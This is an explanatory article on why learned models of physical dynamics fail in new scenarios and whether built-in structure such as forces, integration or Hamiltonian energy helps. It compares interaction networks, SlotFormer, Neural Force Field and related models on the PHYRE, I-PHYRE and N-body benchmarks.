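# Why learned models of physical dynamics fail in new scenarios, and whether built-in physical structure helps

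## Predicting object motion, and what counts as a new scenario

A learned model of physical dynamics is a program, usually a neural network, trained on records of past motion to predict how objects will move. Hand-written simulators predict motion from Newton's laws, and they work well when someone can supply every mass, shape and friction coefficient. Learned models are attractive when some of these values are unknown, as is normal for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

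In one example scene, a ball rests on a block above a ramp, and there is a hole in the floor some way to the right. Someone pulls the block away. The ball drops onto the ramp, rolls, may hit another block, and ends up in the hole or beside it. The prediction task is to work out the whole path from the scene at the first moment, often over a hundred or more small time steps.

A *state* is a description of the scene at one moment. For balls bouncing among obstacles, the state in *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics* (Chang, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) includes each object's position, velocity, orientation and spin, its fixed properties such as mass and size, and global quantities such as gravity and friction. It can leave out acceleration, because a network can infer that from the velocities at two successive steps. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts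 the next state of an environment and can use each prediction as the input for the next. The resulting sequence of predictions is a *rollout*. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, warns that the literature uses "world model" loosely, sometimes for an explicit model of the dynamics and sometimes for any internal representation with predictive value. The explicit sense fits balls and ramps.

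Many learned models of physical dynamics predict well on scenes like their training scenes and badly on others. One question is why this happens. Another is whether it helps to build physics into the model, for instance by having the network output forces, from which a fixed rule computes the motion, instead of outputting the next state directly. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a correct explanation of the failure can still lead to a change that doesn't help, and built-in structure can help for reasons that have little to do with physics. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) divides the second question further by matching separate pieces of physical structure to separate failures, such as drift over a long rollout or a wrong response to a changed physical law.

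Training data never single out one solution, and this underlies both halves of the question. Suppose the recordings all show balls bouncing in the same rectangular box. A network can fit them by learning how balls rebound from walls in general, or by storing, for each place in that box, where a ball goes next. The two solutions make the same predictions on every training example but different ones once a wall is moved. Whatever makes a learner prefer one solution is its *inductive bias*. Chang and colleagues deliberately designed their network to predict velocity rather than position, because predicting position would tie it to the training worlds, and to add up the effects of neighbouring objects, as forces add. Bias matters most when examples are scarce, as in *few-shot learning*, which for physical dynamics means training on one to a few hundred trajectories.

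### Four kinds of change

Researchers call a test scene "new" or "unseen" for at least four different reasons, and some of these make the test much harder than others. Three terms help to sort them. In interpolation, every quantity stays within the range covered by the training data. In composition, familiar values or parts appear in a combination that the training data lack. In extrapolation, at least one quantity falls outside its training range. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) make the same distinctions in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, and they consider a test of how a model responds to a changed physical parameter informative only if the new value lies outside the training range for that parameter.

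The mildest change alters only the starting conditions. For example, the ball starts four centimetres further left or slightly faster. This is interpolation if the new position lies among the training positions, but it becomes extrapolation if the tester moves the action to a region the training data never reach. *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a benchmark for world models that predict video, does this by enlarging the workspace that contains a simulated robot arm's goals.

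A tester can also rearrange familiar objects, which is called composition. A test scene might combine a ramp from one training scene with a seesaw from another, or place the walls in a different pattern. Chang and colleagues trained on rectangular and L-shaped rooms, then tested in rooms with a protruding wall or with free-standing obstacles in the middle, all assembled from the same small building blocks. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) treats composition as a separate category from in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. In the broader usage, "out-of-distribution" includes new combinations as well as new ranges.

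A third kind of change is to add objects or predict further ahead. Chang and colleagues trained on three to five balls and tested on six to eight. *ACWM-Phys* tests with more cubes, a longer rope and more sand. This is extrapolation if we go by the count, but the label depends on how we describe the scene. A model that processes pairs of neighbouring balls receives the same kind of pair as before, only more of them. For that model, eight balls are closer to a new combination than to a new range.

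Predictions become less accurate over longer horizons because each error becomes part of the next input. Collisions make this worse. In *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning*, Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) show a puzzle in which a ball of the right size knocks another off its platform, but a slightly smaller ball, or the same ball placed slightly further left, does not. Worlds of bouncing balls are chaotic, as Chang and colleagues point out, so even a very good predictor eventually drifts from the true path.

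Finally, the physics itself can change. *DreamSAC* (2026) includes tests with unseen gravity and friction and a heavier block. For two simulated walking robots, it trains only on the lower 80 percent of a range of torso masses, joint damping and friction, leaving the top of the range for testing. Those tests require extrapolation, whereas a gravity value halfway between two training values would require only interpolation. Changing a physical law is a bigger change than giving a parameter a new value. For example, attraction might fall off with a different power of distance, or turn into repulsion.

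Real test sets often mix these changes. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a benchmark built on systems such as turbulent flows and reacting chemicals, separates two of them with a five-by-five grid of test conditions. The grid varies the strength of the dynamics and the complexity of the starting state independently, so readers can see which of the two makes a model fail. Much of the head-to-head evidence on forces and integration comes from coarser tests.

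### Three test beds

A within-scenario test uses new instances of scene types in the training data, and a cross-scenario test uses scene types absent from that data. *Neural Force Field* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that predicts forces and integrates them into motion. The paper reports both kinds of test on PHYRE, I-PHYRE and a gravitational N-body task, but the two labels mean something different for each.

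*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) presents puzzles in a simulated two-dimensional world, where balls, bars, sticks and jars fall and collide under constant gravity with a little friction. The player acts once, before anything moves. In the easier version, this means placing a ball of any size in any free spot. The puzzle is solved if two named objects then touch for three seconds. The player sees a coarse image of 256 by 256 cells, which doesn't show masses or velocities. There are 25 templates, each with 100 tasks that share a goal but differ in where the objects start. In the within-template protocol, training and test tasks come from the same templates, so mostly the starting conditions change. The cross-template protocol tests on templates not used in training. Their layouts are new, but the shapes come from the same small set and the physics is unchanged, so this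 protocol mainly tests composition.

The difficulty of PHYRE depends on which templates are in the test set, so Bakhtin and colleagues provide ten fixed splits, or folds, and average results over all ten. Li and colleagues evaluated Neural Force Field on only the first fold, which they describe as among the hardest. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked entrants not to hand-code PHYRE-specific rules or combine learning with extensive PHYRE-specific biases. A general rule that forces cause accelerations seems to comply with this request, since it holds in any mechanical scene.

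Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *I-PHYRE*, made the puzzles interactive. The group overlaps with the one behind Neural Force Field, which is worth remembering when the model's scores come up. Each of the 40 games asks the player to drop every red ball into a hole by removing grey blocks, and the timing of each removal matters because the scene is already in motion. Ten basic games serve for training, each built around one idea such as a pendulum, a seesaw, a spring or a support. The other 30 are for testing:

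- Ten noisy games add distracting blocks to basic ones.
- Ten compositional games chain two basic games together or merge their ideas.
- Ten multi-ball games require the player to sink at least two balls.

Density and friction stay the same throughout, so no game tests new physics.

For the prediction experiments, Li and colleagues gave Neural Force Field ten recorded plays of each of the ten basic games, five successful and five failed, for a total of 100 trajectories. Their within-scenario test uses 20 more plays of each game, which start from the same layout and differ only in which objects are removed and when. This makes the test easier than the word "within" suggests, and easier than PHYRE's within-template protocol, where the objects start in new places.

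The N-body task drops contact altogether. Small bodies move in three dimensions around a heavy central one, under gravity, and the model has to predict their paths from their masses, positions and velocities. In half of the 200 training trajectories the small bodies start at orbital speed, and in the other half at escape speed. The cross-scenario test changes nearly everything that can change while the law of gravity stays fixed:

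| | Training | Within-scenario test | Cross-scenario test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting bodies | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 7 or 9 |
| Time steps | 50 | 50, and also 150 | 150 |
| Starting distance from the centre | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Mass of each orbiting body | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Mass of the central body | 3 to 5, or 7 to 9 | 3 to 5, or 7 to 9 | 3 to 9 |

Central masses between 5 and 7 fall in a gap in the training range, so they require interpolation. The body count, the horizon, the wider starting distances and the heavier orbiting bodies all require extrapolation. Because all these factors change at once, a jump in error cannot be attributed to the number of bodies. The 150-step version of the within-scenario test helps because it changes only the horizon. Having nine bodies also complicates the motion less than one might expect, because at equal distance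 the central body pulls at least twenty times as hard as any single orbiting one. Each path therefore depends mainly on the central body unless two orbiting bodies pass close to each other.

The three test beds are limited because none of them changes a physical law, and only the N-body task takes a physical parameter, the orbiting mass, beyond its training range. Training sets of 100 and 200 trajectories are few-shot in the usual sense, but the PHYRE training set has 12,000, which is small only compared with earlier work on that benchmark.

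### Measuring error and success

The usual measure of a predicted path is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. If $e_t$ is the gap between the predicted and the true value at step $t$, then over $n$ steps

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2+\dots+e_n^2}{n}}.$$

Squaring gives large misses more weight. A prediction that is off by 0.1 at each of four steps has an RMSE of 0.1, while one that is perfect for three steps and off by 0.4 at the last has the same average miss but an RMSE of 0.2. RMSE is also in the simulation's units, so the same proportional mistake gives a larger RMSE on a wide orbit than on a narrow one. Some of any rise in RMSE from the within-scenario to the cross-scenario N-body tests may come from scale alone. In chaotic scenes, a high RMSE late in a rollout is weak evidence of bad physics, because even a nearly correct model would have a high RMSE there. Li and colleagues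 therefore report three more measures for Neural Force Field: the error in the final position, the error in the change of position from step to step, and the correlation between the predicted and true paths, which reflects their shape more than their exact size.

PHYRE scores something else, namely how quickly an agent solves puzzles. The agent may make up to 100 attempts at each task. Let $s_k$ be the percentage of tasks it has solved within $k$ attempts. The score, AUCCESS, is a weighted average of these percentages:

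$$\mathrm{AUCCESS}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} w_k},\qquad w_k=\log(k+1)-\log k.$$

The weights shrink quickly, and the first ten attempts carry about half of the total. The weights sum to $\log 101$, so a task solved on attempt $a$ scores $100\,(1-\log a/\log 101)$ points, and an unsolved task scores 0. Suppose an agent solves one of four tasks on its first attempt, one on its second and one on its tenth, but never solves the fourth. The tasks score 100, 85.0, 50.1 and 0 points, for an AUCCESS of 58.8. A second agent also solves three of the four tasks, but needs 50 attempts for each. Those three tasks score 15.2 points each, for an AUCCESS of 11.4, although both agents have solved 75 percent of the tasks by the end.

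An agent's AUCCESS score depends on more than its world model. In the agents that Girdhar and colleagues built, a search procedure proposes random ball placements, the world model rolls each one out, and a separate classifier predicts whether the rollout ends in a solution. The classifier can compensate for a poor rollout or misclassify an accurate one. Girdhar and colleagues therefore also measured forward-prediction accuracy, the share of moving-object pixels that the model predicts correctly over a ten-second rollout, whether or not the ball's placement solves the puzzle.

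## How the two families of model compute the next state

World models differ in how much of the step from the current state to the next one the network has to learn. In a *transition decoder*, the network maps a learned representation of the current scene directly to the next time step. In a *structured dynamics model*, the network learns a physical quantity, such as force or energy, and a fixed rule computes the motion from it. Some of the best-known transition decoders also use a fixed rule for part of this step, so the boundary between the two families is not sharp.

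### Decoding the next state

Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, introduced the *interaction network*, one of the baselines for Neural Force Field. Its input is a list of objects and a list of relations. Each relation points from a sender to a receiver and can carry attributes, such as the stiffness of a spring. A prediction takes four steps:

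1. For each relation $k$, the model assembles a description $b_k$ of the pair: the difference between the two objects' positions and velocities, their fixed attributes such as mass, and the attributes of the relation.
2. A network $f_R$ turns each description into an effect, $e_k=f_R(b_k)$, which is a list of 50 numbers with no assigned meaning.
3. For each object $j$, the model adds up the effects of all relations that point to it.
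4. A second network $f_O$ decodes that sum, together with the object's own state $o_j$ and any external influence $x_j$ such as gravity, into a prediction $p_j$.

In one line,

$$p_j=f_O\Big(o_j,\;x_j,\;\sum_{k\to j} f_R(b_k)\Big).$$

The model applies the same $f_R$ to every pair and the same $f_O$ to every object, so it accepts any number of objects. Summing makes the order of the neighbours irrelevant. Moving the whole scene a metre to the left does not change the prediction, because $b_k$ contains only differences in position and $f_O$ receives the object's velocity but not its position. The model therefore cannot simply store what happens at each place in the training box.

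In the prediction experiments, $p_j$ contains only the object's horizontal and vertical velocity at the next step. A fixed rule, rather than the network, uses this velocity to update the object's position, and the new position and velocity become the network's next input. So the interaction network already includes some of the physical structure that structured models build in.

The 50 numbers in each effect could encode a force. The simulator that produced the training data computed forces between pairs of objects, divided by mass, and updated velocities and positions. Battaglia and colleagues gave the network each object's inverse mass, so it could in principle learn the same procedure, but nothing in the architecture requires it to. The network is trained only to predict the next velocity, on a million pairs of successive moments one millisecond apart, and any combination of $f_R$ and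 $f_O$ that gets those velocities right is acceptable.

The *Neural Physics Engine*, which Chang and colleagues developed independently in the same year, goes a little further towards Newton. It also encodes pairs, sums the encodings and decodes the result. But it considers only neighbours within a set distance, and its decoder outputs the *change* in velocity:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\Delta v.$$

The model then uses the velocity to update the position. Dividing $\Delta v$ by the time step, about a tenth of a second here, gives an average acceleration, so this model is very close to one that learns forces. The remaining difference is that a nonlinear decoder converts the summed effects into an acceleration. This decoder matters when the number of neighbours changes.

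Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SlotFormer*, start from video, with no list of objects. They first train an encoder to reconstruct frames from a small set of vectors called *slots*. With no labels to guide it, the encoder tends to devote each slot to one object or to the background. The dynamics model is then a transformer, a network that updates each item in a set by mixing in information from the other items, with mixing weights (called attention) that it computes from the items themselves. Write $S_t$ for the slots of frame $t$, $G_t$ for a linear recoding of them, and $P_t$ for a time stamp. Given $T$ frames, the model computes

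$$V=[G_1,\dots,G_T]+[P_1,\dots,P_T],\qquad U=\mathcal{T}(V),\qquad \hat S_{T+1}=\mathrm{Linear}(U_T),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the transformer and $U_T$ its output for the latest frame. All slots in a frame get the same time stamp, so the order of the objects makes no difference. A shortcut connection carries the old slots forward, which leaves the transformer to supply a correction to each one. To predict further, the model drops the oldest frame, appends its own prediction and runs again. Wu and colleagues also train it on its own predictions, so that it meets its own mistakes during training.

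This model is a purer transition decoder than the interaction network. No entry in a slot is labelled as position or velocity, so motion has to be inferred by comparing slots across frames, typically six on one simulated dataset and fifteen on another. Instead of a separate function for pairs of objects, the model uses attention, which takes a weighted average with weights that add up to one. Adding a second, identical neighbour therefore increases the neighbours' combined weight but does not double it, whereas adding a second, equal force doubles the total force.

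### Two meanings of "discrete"

Li and colleagues contrast Neural Force Field with approaches that "rely on discrete latent spaces", where a latent is a hidden representation. The word *discrete* has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

In the first meaning, time is discrete, so the model goes from one frame to the next and represents nothing in between. The interaction network and SlotFormer are both discrete in this sense, although the numbers in their effects and slots can take any value.

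In the second meaning, the representation is discrete because it consists of codes from a finite list. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) describes a clear example, IRIS, an agent that learns to play Atari games inside its own world model. An encoder converts each 64-by-64 image into 16 vectors and replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned table of 512. The indices of those entries are the frame's 16 *tokens*. A transformer then predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time, based on the earlier frames and actions and the tokens already chosen for the new frame. A decoder turns the tokens back into an image.

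Sixteen tokens, each chosen from 512 options, amount to 144 bits, while the raw colour image has nearly 100,000. The encoder therefore has to discard information, which may include details that matter for the physics. In the game *Alien*, Micheli and colleagues found that the 16-token encoder often erased the player's character, a problem that 64 tokens solved. No dynamics model can track an object that the encoder has dropped. The training loss also treats tokens as unordered categories, so it can penalise a code that puts a ball one pixel out as heavily as one that puts it on the far side of the screen.

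The Dreamer family of agents mixes both kinds of representation. In Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the third version (DreamerV3) carries a continuous memory $h_t$ alongside a set of categorical codes $z_t$:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t),\qquad \hat x_t\sim p(\hat x_t\mid h_t,z_t).$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $\hat x_t$ is the reconstructed image, and $\sim$ means sampling from a probability distribution. When the model imagines the future without new images, it uses the sampled $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$. The second version of the model, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), replaced continuous, bell-curve latents with categorical ones. The model moved forward in fixed time steps both before and after that change, so the two meanings of "discrete"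 are independent. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), a successor to IRIS, also mixes discrete and continuous representations. Its transformer predicts the next frame as tokens but receives continuous image embeddings as part of its input.

The interaction network and SlotFormer, the main baselines for Neural Force Field, use discrete time steps but not discrete tokens. Any poor results they have on new scenarios are evidence about direct decoding or widely spaced frames, not about token models such as IRIS, which those experiments do not include. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing tokens when they replaced SlotFormer's slots with image tokens and got sharp pictures with wrong motion.

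### Learning a rate of change, then a force

The structured family grew out of the *neural ODE*, which Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, introduced as a general-purpose network. (ODE stands for ordinary differential equation, an equation for how fast something changes.) The network outputs the rate of change of the state $h$,

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=f(h(t),t,\theta),$$

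where $\theta$ stands for the learned weights. A numerical procedure called an *integrator* turns this rate into a trajectory. The simplest integrator, Euler's method, assumes that the rate stays constant over a short step $\Delta t$:

$$h(t+\Delta t)=h(t)+\Delta t\,f(h(t),t,\theta).$$

Runge-Kutta methods evaluate $f$ several times within each step and combine the results, which is more accurate for smooth motion. Adaptive solvers also adjust the step size. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error between the integrator's trajectory and the recorded one. Chen and colleagues showed how to compute those adjustments by solving a second equation backwards in time, which avoids storing every intermediate step. Observations can come at irregular times, and a user can trade accuracy for speed after training by changing the solver's tolerance.

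Nothing here is specific to mechanics. Suppose that the state is a ball's position $x$ and velocity $v$. A plain neural ODE has separate outputs for $dx/dt$ and $dv/dt$, so the network can assign a rate of change of 0.9 m/s to the position of a ball whose velocity is 1 m/s. That inconsistency alone would put the ball 10 cm out after one second. *Second-order structure* removes the possibility by fixing the first line and learning only the second:

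$$\frac{dx}{dt}=v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=A(x,v).$$

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, treat second-order structure and the use of an ODE as separate inductive biases. The distinction is useful because a model can have either without the other. The Neural Physics Engine, for example, has a rough version of second-order structure but no ODE solver.

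Neural Force Field adds objects and masses. Li and colleagues define the force on an object $q$, with state $z^q$, as

$$F(z^q)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{G}(q)} W\big(f_\theta(z^i)\odot f_\phi(z^q)\big)+b.$$

$\mathcal{G}(q)$ is the set of neighbours that touch $q$ or attract it. The network $f_\theta$ computes a list of features from the state of a neighbour $i$, and a second network, $f_\phi$, does the same for $q$. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry (written $\odot$). The matrix $W$ then maps the products linearly to the few components of a force, and $b$ is a constant. Multiplication helps with gravity, for example, because if the matching features of $i$ and $q$ are their masses, the product is the $m_i m_q$ in Newton's law. The dependence on distance is harder to represent because no single product of a feature of $i$ and a feature of $q$ gives an inverse square, so the network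 has to approximate it with a weighted sum of many products.

From there the motion follows by fixed rules. Dividing by the mass $m^q$ gives the acceleration, one integration gives the velocity, and a second gives the position:

$$v(t)=v(0)+\int_0^t \frac{F(z^q)}{m^q}\,dt,\qquad x(t)=x(0)+\int_0^t v\,dt.$$

When the masses are unknown, the model treats the network's output directly as an acceleration and has to learn the effect of mass from properties that correlate with it, such as an object's size. In PHYRE, the model extracts shape features from object masks (the outlines of the objects in the image) and outputs a torque as well as a force. It then shifts and rotates the masks to draw the next frame.

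The network is trained without data on the true forces. The loss compares predicted states with recorded ones over short pieces of each trajectory (six of 150 steps in I-PHYRE, five of 50 in the N-body task). Li and colleagues chose short pieces to encourage the network to learn local rules rather than the overall shape of a path. The integration can also run backwards, from a desired final state to the starting conditions that would produce it.

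The force equation does not enforce several physical constraints. Swapping $i$ and $q$ need not give an equal and opposite force, so the model can violate Newton's third law. The model also need not conserve energy, which is helpful here because the velocities in $z^i$ and $z^q$ let it represent friction. As published, the equation passes the two objects' states, including their positions, through separate networks, so there is no guarantee that the prediction still holds when the whole scene is shifted. The interaction network does have this guarantee, so it is more constrained in this respect, even though it is supposedly the less structured model.

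### Motion from a learned energy

A *Hamiltonian network* learns an energy instead of a force. In classical mechanics, one function of the positions $q$ and momenta $p$, the Hamiltonian $H(q,p)$, determines all the motion of a closed system:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

For a mass on a spring, with both constants set to 1, $H=\tfrac12 q^2+\tfrac12 p^2$. If someone stretches the spring to $q=1$ and lets go, $p$ is 0, so the position is momentarily still and the momentum changes at a rate of $-1$: the spring pulls back. In general, the energy changes at the rate

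$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{dt}+\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt},$$

and inserting the two equations of motion makes the terms cancel. Whatever function $H$ is, the motion conserves it.

In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) use a neural network to compute $H$, a single number. Automatic differentiation gives the slopes of $H$, and training adjusts the network until those slopes match the observed rates of change. An integrator then produces the trajectory. Greydanus and colleagues objected to predicting the next state directly because time is continuous, which makes fixed steps artificial, and because small errors let the energy of a simulated system drift up or down until an orbit decays or flies apart.

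The second complaint needs some care, because the network conserves its own learned energy exactly (up to solver error) and the true energy only as far as the two agree. Training constrains the slopes of $H$ and not its values. As Gruver and colleagues point out, two functions can have similar slopes everywhere and still drift far apart. They also note that an unrestricted $H$ does not provide second-order structure, because $\partial H/\partial p$ can be any function at all. Many later versions therefore split the energy into a kinetic and a potential part,

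$$H(q,p)=\tfrac12\,p^{\top}M^{-1}(q)\,p+V(q),$$

with separate networks for the inverse mass matrix $M^{-1}$ and the potential $V$. Positions then change only through momentum, and potential forces act only on momentum.

Friction breaks the scheme, since a system with friction has no conserved energy to learn. When Greydanus and colleagues trained on recordings of a real pendulum, which slowly lost energy, their network kept the energy roughly constant anyway. Later models add the missing terms. *Symplectic ODE-Net* (2019) brought in a control input, such as a motor's torque, and trained the model through a neural ODE. Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Dissipative SymODEN*, added friction as well:

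$$\begin{bmatrix}\dot q\\ \dot p\end{bmatrix}=\left(\begin{bmatrix}0&I\\-I&0\end{bmatrix}-D(q)\right)\begin{bmatrix}\partial H/\partial q\\ \partial H/\partial p\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0\\ g(q)\end{bmatrix}u.$$

A dot means a rate of change, $I$ is the identity matrix, $u$ is the known control input, and $g$ describes how strongly the input acts. Physicists call this the *port-Hamiltonian* form. Four networks learn $M^{-1}$, $V$, $g$ and the dissipation matrix $D$. The architecture builds $D$ as the product of a matrix and its transpose, so the energy cannot rise without a control input.

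One of their test systems is a pendulum with $H=1.5p^2+5(1-\cos q)$ and a single nonzero entry of 0.1 in $D$. The slope $\partial H/\partial p$ is $3p$, so friction contributes $-0.1\times 3p=-0.3p$, and the full momentum equation is $\dot p=-5\sin q-0.3p+u$. At the bottom of the swing with $p=1$, the pendulum has an energy of 1.5 and loses it to friction at a rate of 0.9 per unit of time. In the version of this task with position and momentum data, the learned inverse mass and control term were close to their true values but the learned dissipation matrix was not, so a model with separate physical terms can still learn some of them incorrectly.

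*Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Learning Explicit Time-Dependent Dynamical Systems* (2021) handles unmeasured driving forces by learning the energy, a damping term and a force $F(t)$ that depends only on time. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same equation for masses on springs, with and without damping. A learned $F(t)$ describes only one schedule of pushes. If the schedule changes in a new scenario, the energy and damping terms may carry over, but the model has to relearn $F(t)$.

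| Model | What it receives | What it learns | How it gets the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction network | Object states, relations, external influences | Effects between pairs; next velocity | Moves each object by its velocity |
| Neural Physics Engine | States of nearby objects at two successive steps | Effects between pairs; change in velocity | Updates velocity, then position |
| SlotFormer | Slots from one or more video frames | A correction to each slot | Adds the correction |
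| IRIS | Image tokens and actions | Probabilities of the next tokens | Samples tokens one by one |
| DreamerV3 | Images or other sensor data, and actions | A continuous memory; probabilities of codes | Updates the memory, samples codes |
| Neural ODE | Any state vector | Its rate of change | Integrates once |
| Neural Force Field | Object states or masks, neighbours, sometimes masses | The force on each object | Divides by mass, integrates twice |
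| Hamiltonian network | Positions and momenta | One energy function | Takes slopes, integrates |
| Dissipative SymODEN | Positions and momenta (or angles and their velocities), control input | Inverse mass, potential, friction, effect of the control | Port-Hamiltonian equation, integrates |
| Port-Hamiltonian network | Positions, momenta, time | Energy, damping, time-dependent force | Port-Hamiltonian equation, integrates |

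The table mixes two kinds of structure, in how the state changes over time and in how a scene breaks down into objects and pairs. The interaction network has mostly the second kind, while the Hamiltonian networks described here have mostly the first. These Hamiltonian networks take the coordinates of the entire system as a single fixed-length input, so a network built for two bodies cannot accept a third. Neural Force Field has both kinds of structure, so if it outperformed a plain Hamiltonian network in a scene with extra objects, that would not be evidence that modeling forces works better than modeling energies.

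### A thin wall between two frames

Li and colleagues illustrate the case for integration with a drawing of a ball that is on one side of a wall in one frame and on the other side in the next. Suppose a point-sized ball at 0.8 m is moving at 1 m/s towards a wall that extends from 0.875 to 0.925 m. If frames are 0.2 s apart and the ball keeps going, it is at 1.0 m in the next frame. It doesn't overlap the wall in either frame, so a rule of the form "push back whatever overlaps" never applies.

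A transition decoder can still predict this correctly. The correct answer for a perfect bounce is 0.75 m, because the ball reaches the wall after 0.075 s and travels back for the remaining 0.125 s. But the network has to detect that the path crosses the wall, time the impact and work out the rebound, all in one step. If the wall were 5 cm further away, the answer would be 0.85 m. The decoder must learn how the outcome depends on distance, speed and frame spacing together, and 100 training trajectories cover few of the combinations.

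With steps of 0.005 s, the ball advances 5 mm at a time. It reaches the wall at step 15 and would emerge at step 25 if nothing stopped it, so about ten steps fall inside the wall. A local rule is now enough, because a constant push that decelerates the ball at 20 m/s² stops it about halfway through the wall and returns it to the near face at roughly its original speed. The same push works wherever the wall stands. The training data can be coarser, because the integrator fills in the steps between recorded frames.

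Even with small steps, that soft push keeps the ball inside the wall for a tenth of a second, far longer than a hard bounce would. A stiffer push shortens the contact but needs smaller steps. At 300 m/s², for example, each 0.005 s step changes the velocity by 1.5 m/s. Euler's method moves the ball using the velocity from the start of each step, so the ball is still inside the wall when its velocity reaches −0.5 and then −2 m/s. It leaves at 3.5 m/s instead of the correct 1 m/s.

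The original interaction network would not miss the wall, because Battaglia and colleagues used steps of one millisecond, which would put about fifty positions inside the wall. The drawing is therefore a good argument against widely spaced frames but a weaker one against decoders. Widely spaced frames are common in practice, though. For PHYRE, for example, Li and colleagues recorded one frame every 60 simulator steps.

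### From two neighbours to nine

The number of objects creates a different problem. In the N-body task, each orbiting body has one or two neighbours (including the central body) in training and seven or nine in the cross-scenario test. The following is an inference from the equations, not an experimental result.

Suppose that each neighbour contributes an effect of size 1 and that the correct acceleration equals the sum. Training then supplies only the sums 1 and 2. A nonlinear decoder can fit these equally well by returning the sum itself or by capping it at 2, but the capped version outputs 2 when the sum is 7. A linear map multiplies the sum by a constant, which the training data fix at 1, so it outputs 7 for seven neighbours. In Neural Force Field, $W$ is linear, so applying it to each neighbour's features and adding the results is the same as applying it to the summed features. Apart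 from the constant $b$, the force from nine neighbours is by construction the sum of nine pairwise forces.

The hidden effects that an interaction network adds up can grow with the number of neighbours, even though the total physical force hardly grows in this task because the central body dominates. Suppose that every effect, however weak the neighbour, contains a stray 0.3 in one of its 50 entries. With one or two neighbours in training, the decoder learns to discount a sum of 0.3 or 0.6. With seven or nine, it receives 2.1 or 2.7, and its response to those values is arbitrary. Consistent with this account, Battaglia and colleagues report that penalising large effects during training improved predictions for different numbers of objects.

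This failure is possible but not inevitable. Interaction networks trained on six bodies still predicted well for twelve, though doubling the count is a milder change than going from two to nine. The linear map also has weaknesses. If every learned pairwise force is slightly too strong, the errors from all nine neighbours add up. Adding pairwise forces is exactly right for gravity but suits a stack of rigid blocks less well, because the force between the lower two depends on what rests on top of them.

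### An integrated force is also a discrete update

Calling one family discrete and the other continuous exaggerates the contrast. A computer can only take finite steps, and Li and colleagues use Euler's method, with a step size of 0.005 in I-PHYRE and 0.025 in PHYRE. Written out, one step of their model is

$$v_{k+1}=v_k+\Delta t\,\frac{F(z_k)}{m},\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta t\,v_k.$$

Integrating with a fixed time step maps one state to the next, as a transition decoder does. A transition decoder can also work like an integrator. Chen and colleagues start by observing that a network layer of the form $h_{t+1}=h_t+f(h_t)$ is an Euler step. SlotFormer has this form because it adds a correction to each slot, but it integrates an unlabelled vector instead of a position.

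The models differ in the size of their steps and in the form of the update, meaning which parts are fixed and which the network must learn. SlotFormer fixes only the addition of the correction. The interaction network fixes how position follows from velocity. The Neural Physics Engine does too, and it also fixes the addition of a learned change to the old velocity. Neural Force Field fixes everything except the force. As for step size, a model with steps of 0.005 s applies its network 40 times between frames 0.2 s apart, which takes more computation but makes each application easier to learn.

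The two kinds of model also handle the time step differently. A decoder's weights are fitted to one time step, so a network trained on frames 0.2 s apart cannot predict what happens after 0.1 s. In the force model, $\Delta t$ is an explicit number that a user can change. But a force fitted with large Euler steps will partly compensate for the error of those steps, so it may be less accurate with a different step.

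A decoder that jumps from frame to frame and a force model that takes many small steps between frames differ in both the form of the update and the step size. If the force model performs better, either difference could be the reason. Separating their effects requires running both models at the same step size, as Li and colleagues did in one of their ablations.

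## Theory: what the training data leave undetermined

Whichever way a model computes the next state, several different laws may fit its training data. Suppose that gravity is 9.8 m/s² in every training scene and that the model receives its strength, $g$, as an input. A model that has learned the correct acceleration, $a=g$, fits these scenes perfectly, but so do a model that ignores the input and always uses 9.8 and one that computes $a=g^2/9.8$. More scenes with the same gravity would not distinguish the three, because their predictions would be identical. When gravity is 4.9 m/s², they predict accelerations of 4.9, 9.8 and 2.45 m/s², so a ball that starts at rest falls 2.45, 4.9 or 1.2 metres in the first second. A single training scene with a different, nonzero gravity would have ruled out both wrong models. Integrating forces doesn't help, because a force model that has learned the constant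 9.8 gets the fall wrong even if it integrates accurately.

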